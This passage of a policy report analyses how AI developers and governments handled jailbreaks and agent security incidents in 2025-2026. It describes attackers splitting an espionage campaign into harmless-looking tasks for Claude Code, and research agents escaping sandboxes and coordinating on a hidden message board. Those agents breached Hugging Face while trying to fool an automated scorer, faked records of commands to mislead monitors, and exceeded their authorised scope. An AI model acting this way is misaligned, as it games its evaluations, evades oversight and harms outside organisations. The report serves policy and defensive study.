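These numbers are invented, and some real stages would be much harder to unlock than others. But the example shows how a novice with enough narrow jailbreaks could do almost as well as one with a universal jailbreak.

How many jailbreaks an attacker can collect depends on how fast the developer fixes them. If people find two a week and each stays open for five weeks, about ten are open at any time. Halving the repair time leaves about five, which is too few for the novice in this example. A rater who scores each jailbreak separately will miss the combined risk. Anthropic lets raters raise a jailbreak's severity level when it combines with other open findings, but they can only consider findings they know about.

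Longer attacks also give defenders more chances to block or notice them. If each step had an independent 2% chance of exposing the attacker, a 100-step attack would be exposed about 87% of the time. However, an automated attack can go through 100 steps in minutes, before anyone has responded to an alert.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that relied on splitting up the work. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

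The attackers lied about their purpose and divided the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

If this account is right, safeguards that judge one request at a time can miss an attack made of harmless-looking parts. The sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection, which supports the idea that long attacks get noticed, but some intrusions had already succeeded. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

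The campaign also exposes a weakness in severity scales. GTG-1002 relied mostly on free, widely available hacking tools, so many of Claude's individual outputs might have scored 0 for capability gain. Claude mainly let the group work faster and with less labour. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although several low-risk actors used more than its 30 attack techniques. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude chain the stages of an attack together. The three researchers work for Anthropic, which designed the risk score.

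Almost everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that the company had left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attack. Some security researchers called Anthropic's report "made up" or said it overstated the incident, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Outsiders can't verify the link to China, the number of intrusions or Claude's share of the work. The report embarrassed Anthropic but also advertised what Claude could do.

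There is better evidence for a later case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, which it links to Russia, that used Claude to automate espionage against Ukrainian and other European targets. Microsoft had already independently reported on one of the group's methods, so another company had seen part of the same activity. Anthropic also says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Banning GTG-1002's accounts may have stopped that group, but others could still use the same approach.

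Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. This supports the claim that minor failures of strong safeguards do little harm. But the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two months of that period, and attackers could instead use older Claude models with weaker safeguards. The finding also covers only misuse that Anthropic could detect.

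### From a report to a repair

Once someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to reproduce it, judge its severity, change the safeguards and test them again. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, it said it had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, and asked experts to comment. By its account, it then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. After the June bypass, the government's CAISI also tested the new cyber classifier.

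Few cases have published dates:

| Case | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic trained a new classifier | At most three weeks |
| Universal jailbreak reported to xAI, October 2025 | The researcher had received only an automated reply by August 2026 | At least nine months |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Anthropic investigated and banned accounts | Ten days after detection |
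| Stolen key to a business's Claude account | An attacker used it against other organisations | About three weeks |
| Fable 5's overly broad biology classifier, June 2026 | Anthropic released a narrower one | 59 days |

Only the Amazon and xAI cases involve jailbreaks that researchers reported, and neither is typical. Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry in June because the government was keeping its best models off the market. Fable 5 was also offline for most of the repair, so the case doesn't show that a developer can fix a jailbreak on a live model before attackers use it.

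Three weeks to fix a jailbreak is slow compared with a modern attack. In one breach that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A slow repair can still be safe if a researcher finds the jailbreak first and keeps it secret, but if a criminal finds it first, much of the harm may happen before the developer learns of it.

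Disagreements about what counts as a jailbreak, such as the one between Anthropic and Pliny the Liberator in June, can further delay a fix. A developer that doesn't accept a finding as a flaw has no reason to fix it. The developer may be right, but if it keeps its assessment private, outsiders can't easily tell.

At the end of June, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed the severity. However, it set no deadline for confirming the severity or completing the repair.

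Developers also disagree about how quickly anyone can fix a jailbreak. Google has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In their August article for AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave dispute this, saying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If Google is right, jailbreaks could stay open for a long time, which weakens the case for tolerating them during repair.

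### Safe ways to report a jailbreak

Anthropic runs two reporting programmes through HackerOne, with very different rules. Under one, anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but they are not paid.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks of its classifiers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that, for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers must first be admitted and sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement forbids them to disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI has similar terms.

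Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less, excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper sent xAI the unanswered report in October 2025, with evidence that its model had given detailed instructions for a chemical weapon. He and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports partly because a written record of a flaw could help someone sue them.

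They propose four changes that developers could make now:

- Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish how they grade severity and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
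- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover every serious type of harm.
- Developers should regularly share data on jailbreaks and repairs with each other.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies of a flaw at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix it before researchers could publish. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

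The proposal would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Under the present agreements, it is unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one developer may warn the others, so it could be fixed on one model and still work on the rest. A clearing house would hold working jailbreaks that criminals and spies would want to steal, so it would need strong security and should keep full prompts only as long as developers need them.

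### Thirty days of data

Without records of past conversations, a developer that learns of a jailbreak can't tell whether anyone has already used it. Anthropic's 30-day data retention lets investigators look for earlier use and for attacks that are visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff can't normally read the data, but a small group of approved reviewers can when, for example, an automated system flags possible harm. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

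The 30 days would cover the ten-day GTG-1002 investigation or the three weeks in which an attacker used the stolen key. But if a criminal used a jailbreak in early July and a researcher reported it in mid-August, the early conversations might have been deleted unless monitoring had already flagged them.

Many businesses objected even to 30 days of data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) notes that the policy overrode agreements under which Anthropic kept none of a customer's data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms also struggled to reconcile the policy with their privacy obligations.

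In September, Anthropic changed its approach. It announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention until the system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that this temporary option also covers Fable 5.2, released in November. The classifiers still check all traffic in real time.

The exemption leaves a gap where Anthropic has already seen misuse. The company told customers that attackers had stolen businesses' credentials and that such thefts were hard to detect without monitoring traffic. If a thief uses an exempt business's account, the classifiers may still block individual requests, but investigators will have much less data for finding a pattern across them. The new system could close this gap if customers review their data promptly and share what they find.

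### What false alarms cost

A developer can often close a jailbreak quickly by blocking more requests, as Anthropic did in June, but this also affects legitimate users. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch to the weaker model. Some of those switches were correct, so false alarms affected a smaller share of sessions. Still, most of the people affected were probably harmless, because attackers are rare. If 50,000 sessions in a million triggered the switch and 100 of the million were malicious, at least 99.8% of the switches would have affected legitimate users.

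The classifiers also affect some users more than others, which the average doesn't show. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write letters might never notice them, while a security specialist or biologist might trigger them throughout the day.

The biology safeguards show that a developer can later reduce the burden on legitimate users. Blocking almost all biology queries at first let Anthropic release Fable 5 weeks or months sooner. Ordinary users then waited 59 days for the August revision, which let through many more questions about everyday health, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development.

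False alarms can also weaken the safeguards. Forrester predicted that the first document most security teams shared about Fable 5 would be a list of ways around its restrictions. If so, frustrated defenders would be searching for and sharing jailbreaks, and attackers could get hold of the list. A fix that blocks too much legitimate work could therefore lead people to find the next jailbreak sooner.

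### The missing records

To test both claims properly, researchers would need a record of when each jailbreak was first used, reported and fixed, how many accounts used it, and any harm that followed. The record should also show whether the fix stopped close variants and how many additional harmless requests it blocked.

Developers hold most of this information, though customers will hold some of it under Anthropic's new storage system. Victims and police may know what an attack did but not which model the attacker used.

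Anthropic already publishes similar information about other people's software. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) tracks the flaws that Claude finds in open-source programs. Outside security firms help check the findings and notify the programs' maintainers. A comparable dashboard for jailbreaks could show repair times and confirmed misuse without revealing how any of the jailbreaks worked.

Developers would have good reason to keep models online during repairs if they fixed most narrow jailbreaks within days and searches of past traffic rarely found that attackers had used them. If attackers had often used jailbreaks before anyone reported them, faster repairs would help less, and the case for restricting access as soon as a report arrived would be stronger. Even if searches found no misuse of 100 jailbreaks, the true share misused could still be up to about 3%. Developers would also have to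 search for earlier use as soon as each report arrived, before the evidence was deleted under the 30-day limit.

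## How partial responses fared in 2026

Developers seldom publish how long a jailbreak kept working, but in 2026 they published more about how they responded when their own models broke into outside computer systems. We know when those responses happened and what happened after one of them, so they allow a rough test of whether limited measures work.

Most of these cases involved no jailbreak. The models were doing tests or training exercises, and nobody had asked them to attack the systems they entered. Some of the usual safeguards were turned off, as is common in capability tests. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI found that its normal product setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure in the same kind of test. The break-in is therefore weak evidence of how well the public safeguards resist a hostile customer.

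Some lessons still carry over. The agents, like human attackers, kept looking for another way through when one closed. Someone also had to judge from early signs how far the problem reached, and decide what evidence would justify a restart. But limited measures could work more easily here than against a jailbreak, because a pause in training takes no product away from customers and removes all risk from the paused work while it lasts. In a jailbreak, an attacker whose favourite model goes offline can switch to another.

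### The repair of early July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to May. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know about the message board or what the agents used it for.

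On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff blocked one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI then restarted its cyber evaluations. On 8 July, the date OpenAI's timeline gives for the completed rebuild, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new board.

A far worse incident followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

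This is the clearest failure of a narrow measure in the record. Staff repaired a damaged service, but the repair did not address the cause of the agents' conduct. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a very hard hacking test. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI says one main cause of the attack was agents trying to look up solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents still had the same unsolved tasks and the same incentive to cheat after the service was rebuilt.

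A developer that patches one reported jailbreak without looking for the weakness behind it could make the same mistake. But the July repair doesn't show that every small measure would have failed. Much of this might not have happened if the agents had learned to report a broken task and stop, which OpenAI has since begun to train its models to do.

### The August pause

The second response was much larger. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then let work resume gradually under new controls. OpenAI also quarantined the internal model that had led the attack and paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding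 at tasks) of the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, 39 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

The two-week pause fitted the incident poorly. It applied to models intended for release, but the model behind most of the attack was for internal research only, and the attack took place during an evaluation. The other restrictions covered research models and evaluations, so the response as a whole fitted the incident better than the pause, its best-known part, did.

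OpenAI restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, including monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions, which had not been running on the July evaluations. The company now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule applies to a single run and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to an investigation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

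OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but investigators had used what they learned from the same incident to improve the monitoring techniques, so the monitors may still miss an unfamiliar attack.

### A second incident and a broader pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The company then paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.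 This pause was slightly shorter than the summer pause but covered more.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The company said the agents used a mixture of unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes to escape their isolated test computers, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and mistakes the agents found, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting runs down. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, though this doesn't rule out routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect.

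One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The flaw was therefore already present when OpenAI hardened and tested its environments in the summer, and those tests seem to have missed it.

The most important change was to train frontier models without live internet access. In the summer, OpenAI had added controls to isolate its higher-risk work from the internet. From October, it would train models to browse using stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI called this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. A model trained this way may still misbehave, but it has to get past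 more barriers to harm anyone outside the company.

### Releasing and withholding Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical cyber level, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later tests removed most of the doubt, as Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks.

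OpenAI still released the model in September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying subscribers. It withheld the most advanced cyber functions from the public. A small group of testers got them first, and other defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, a monitor checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. For customers who reach the model through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

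Of the year's measures, this one kept the most benefit for the public while restricting the function that worried the company. Its effect on crime is hard to judge because success would mean attacks that never happened. The September incident is not evidence against the measure, because it occurred in OpenAI's research environment rather than among Astra's customers.

The evidence for Astra's safety also became outdated quickly. Astra had stayed within its authorised targets throughout OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Sol's failure rate as 48% instead of 56%. Within a month of Astra's release, OpenAI was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying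 within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. A good result for one version is therefore a poor guide to the next, even when the developer has made the behaviour a priority.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also a limited measure. OpenAI withheld one version because of a fault in the model's behavior and kept selling its existing products. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, on 17 November. The explanation Bloomberg quotes gives no score that GPT-6.1 missed or that its successor had to reach, so outsiders can't use it to check whether OpenAI fixed the problem or became more willing to accept it. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, because it was raising money and Anthropic was about to go public.

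The newer model reached subscribers and business customers with wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, also received the Critical cyber rating. In August the possibility of that rating had slowed a flagship model's development, but by November OpenAI was selling an everyday assistant that had it. That is reasonable if the safeguards are as good as OpenAI believes, but the rating now determines which safeguards a model must have and no longer works as a signal to stop.

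### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic had similar problems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July and traced them to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

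Anthropic chose which activities to stop by how risky they were, whereas OpenAI's two-week training pause depended on whether it planned to release the model. Anthropic's approach seems better suited to failures that arise in particular tests, because a research model can do as much damage in those tests as a future product. However, developers use cyber evaluations to learn whether a model has become dangerous, so a long halt to these evaluations would leave the company knowing less about its next model.

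### Who decided and who could check

OpenAI chose each of its measures, set the conditions for ending it and judged whether it had met them.

| Trigger | Measure | Length | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents crash a shared service, 4 July | Block a known weakness, remove credentials and rebuild | About three days | Repairs finished |
| OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack, 20 July | Pause training of models meant for release, and hold the largest run | Two weeks for the pause, and until 28 August for the largest run | New safety and security requirements in place |
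| GPT-6 Astra may be at the Critical level, 7 August | Delay the release, then withhold the strongest cyber functions from the public | Release began on 3 September, with the functions still restricted | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| A research model reaches the internet, 20 September | Pause training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Weaknesses fixed, and no live internet during training |
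| GPT-6.1 Astra falls short on staying within scope, late September | Withhold that version | Permanent | None, as a later version replaced it |

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying the July attack, with closer access than outsiders usually get. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse more than a thousand very long records of the agents' work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it noted in the report every cut that was important to its conclusions.

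METR's task was to establish how the agents had behaved. The incidents in May and OpenAI's planned repairs were outside its remit, so its report can't confirm that the summer's measures were adequate. One finding is still relevant to those measures. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the real one. All the cases it saw were small, but a monitor that relies on such records can be misled when they are false.

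In a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. They had assessed the system as it stood by 21 July, so their findings don't show that the same gaps were still open in September.

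In the Fable 5 case, by Anthropic's account, government testers tried the revised safeguards before the public regained access. In these accounts, neither the companies nor reviewers describe a comparable outside check for OpenAI's two restarts. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents and whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address them. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. That could be longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses, so a developer that waited for the results would have to pause for longer or restart only its safer work.

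### What a second incident can prove

The length of the summer pause was probably not its main problem, since the second pause was shorter. The events of September are some evidence that the summer pause was too small. The later tests exposed weaknesses that the earlier ones had missed, and OpenAI responded by cutting off live internet access during frontier training. But harder testing before the August restart might have achieved more than several extra weeks of waiting.

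The summer measures may also have done too little about how the models learned. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack, and that training then reinforced this behavior. Stronger containment doesn't remove the behavior from the model. OpenAI was also changing its training, but a model that had already learned to probe could still do so in September.

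The September incident may instead have happened before the repairs were complete. On 18 August a significant number of research tasks had not yet moved to more secure systems, and eight days later OpenAI was still introducing stronger isolation. If so, the measures may have been sound, but OpenAI restarted its largest run too soon.

The dates of the incidents don't show whether the summer's measures worked. According to OpenAI's accounts, unintended internet access occurred on 26 May, 8 July and 20 September, leaving gaps of 43 and 74 days. If such incidents happen at random, once every 43 days on average, a gap of 74 days or more would occur about 18% of the time even if the measures had achieved nothing. If the measures had halved that rate, there would still be about a 23% chance of an incident within 23 days of the August restart. The longer gap is therefore weak evidence of success,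 and the quick recurrence is weak evidence of failure. Training was also on hold for part of the longer gap, which would have made an incident less likely anyway.

The three well-known incidents are only part of the total, since by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The severity of each incident may be more informative than the count. In July the agents broke into several companies and OpenAI took 11 days to notice. In September a model gained limited access, and OpenAI says it contained the problem. This suggests that the summer's work reduced the damage, though it didn't prevent a second escape. Almost all the evidence for this reduction comes from OpenAI.

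The sample is tiny, with five measures at one company and two halts at another, and several of these overlapped. It is also unknown whether stopping all frontier work would have worked better. If OpenAI had done so in July and not resumed until it had run September's tests, it might have avoided the second incident, or someone might have made the same configuration error after a later restart. A developer could learn more by giving the same model the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of its old research environment and in the new one, then letting outsiders compare how often it escapes from each.

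## Measures short of a shutdown and what would justify each

A public authority that learns of a jailbreak could in principle ask for the same range of responses OpenAI chose for itself in 2026. The table lists eight measures for a model that runs on its developer's servers, roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Measure | Risk it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the flaw and a deadline for repair | None until the repair is ready | Little beyond staff time |
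| Closer monitoring | Repeated misuse, because staff can spot a pattern and ban accounts | Computing power, staff time and customers' privacy |
| Wider blocking | The reported technique and its close variants | More false alarms for harmless users |
| Fallback to a weaker model for a whole subject | Whatever the stronger model adds in that subject | Worse answers for everyone who works in it |
| Disabling one function, such as writing exploits | Nearly all misuse of that function | Its legitimate uses, including defence |
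| Verified users only | Misuse by people the developer can't identify | Access for private users and small organisations |
| Suspension | All misuse of the model while the suspension lasts | All legitimate use during that time |
| Withdrawal | All future misuse of the model | All future legitimate use |

The order of these measures depends on who is affected. A security company might rather verify its identity than lose the exploit function, while a student would rather lose the function. A developer can also combine measures, for example by monitoring more closely while it retrains a classifier.

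Sending requests to a weaker model does not reduce the risk if that model can do the same harm, as Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could in the Amazon case.

### Why export controls proved blunt

A developer can take any of these steps with its own model, but most governments can't order all of them. The US government used export controls in June because they were quick. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department can send one without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. It has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

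Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter gave two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign national worldwide.

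Export controls restrict access by nationality and location, but the danger from a jailbreak depends on what someone asks the model to do. The order barred a Canadian lawyer from drafting a contract with Fable 5 but would have let an American criminal use the reported bypass. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* adds that the rules were built for separate transfers of an identifiable item, not for a service that people can use at any time. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly, so the order led to a shutdown for everyone.

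Export controls can be partial. Lutnick's second letter exempted approved organisations and their foreign staff, and a licence can carry conditions. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could also publish technical thresholds in a holding category for items not yet on its control list, so that every developer would know which models concern the department. Even with these changes, the government would mainly control who receives a model. It could use a licence to bargain for a better classifier, as it seems to have done in June, but the model would be unavailable in the meantime.

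It's also unclear whether the power exists. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that this suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Commerce could reply that access lets foreign developers copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

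No court settled the matter. Legion, a legal software start-up with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

### The June executive order and what followed

The government had planned a gentler system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June, requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

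The order's section on frontier models says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement by letter. The order did not directly rule this out, because the limit applies only to that section and agencies keep their other powers, but a developer that had read the section would not have expected the letter. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accuses the administration of reaching for "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

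*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. The framework is confidential, so its terms are known only from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The framework explicitly exempts open models once they are released, so it doesn't cover the substitutes that attackers are most likely to use. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models.

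The final text also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026). One person familiar with the talks summed up the text's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

Later US measures are voluntary too. Six companies promised internal controls and outside audits in a one-page accord on 29 September (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). In October three agencies published ten practices for responding to incidents during training and testing, which include confirming that agents are contained before they resume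 work (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

An auditor may notice that a developer repairs jailbreaks too slowly, but no official can order the repair under these arrangements. A US official who learns of a bypass after release can ask for any measure in the table, but among the powers described here, only export controls can force a developer to act, and those start by cutting off access.

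### Europe and the states

The European Union has a much wider range of powers. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model (Article 91 of the AI Act), and can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can ask for a risk to be reduced only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.

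The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may talk to the developer before making a request under Article 93, and the developer can offer commitments. A developer that doesn't comply with a request can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. They would suit a narrow jailbreak better than an export licence does, because the Commission can ask for a repair without cutting off customers. But gathering documents and evaluating a model could take longer than an attacker needs, and a model withdrawn from the European market remains available elsewhere.

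California, New York and Illinois have also legislated on frontier AI. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws rely on fines, and neither lets the state suspend a model because someone has found a bypass. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody would usually fall outside California's definition of a critical incident. Axios reports that the state laws also fail to cover what happened at Hugging Face. These laws could give officials earlier notice of serious trouble, but the developer or another authority would still have to choose a response.

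### Comparing a partial measure with a suspension

Suppose an authority did have the full range of powers. It could choose the measure with the lowest total cost, counting both what the measure itself costs and the expected harm it leaves:

Total cost = cost of the measure + (expected harm without it × share of harm that remains)

In a hypothetical case, suspending a model costs $50 million a day and removes all the risk. A partial measure, such as wider blocking, costs $5 million a day. The table shows the total daily cost in millions of dollars when the partial measure removes 90% of the risk and when it removes only 50%.

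| Expected harm with no action | No action | Partial measure, 90% | Partial measure, 50% | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5.2 | 6 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 11 | 35 | 50 |
| 200 | 200 | 25 | 105 | 50 |
| 600 | 600 | 65 | 305 | 50 |

Suspension costs $45 million a day more than the partial measure. If the partial measure leaves 10% of the harm, suspension is worth the extra cost only when the expected harm exceeds $450 million a day, since 10% of that is $45 million. If it leaves half the harm, the threshold falls to $90 million a day. An official therefore needs to know how well the partial measure works almost as much as how dangerous the jailbreak is.

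The $50 million has to include the developer's lost sales, flaws that defenders don't find in time, and work that customers can't finish. Steptoe, a law firm, concluded from June that businesses should not let anything critical depend on one model. Preparing for another suspension costs them money even if none comes. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls also push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives.

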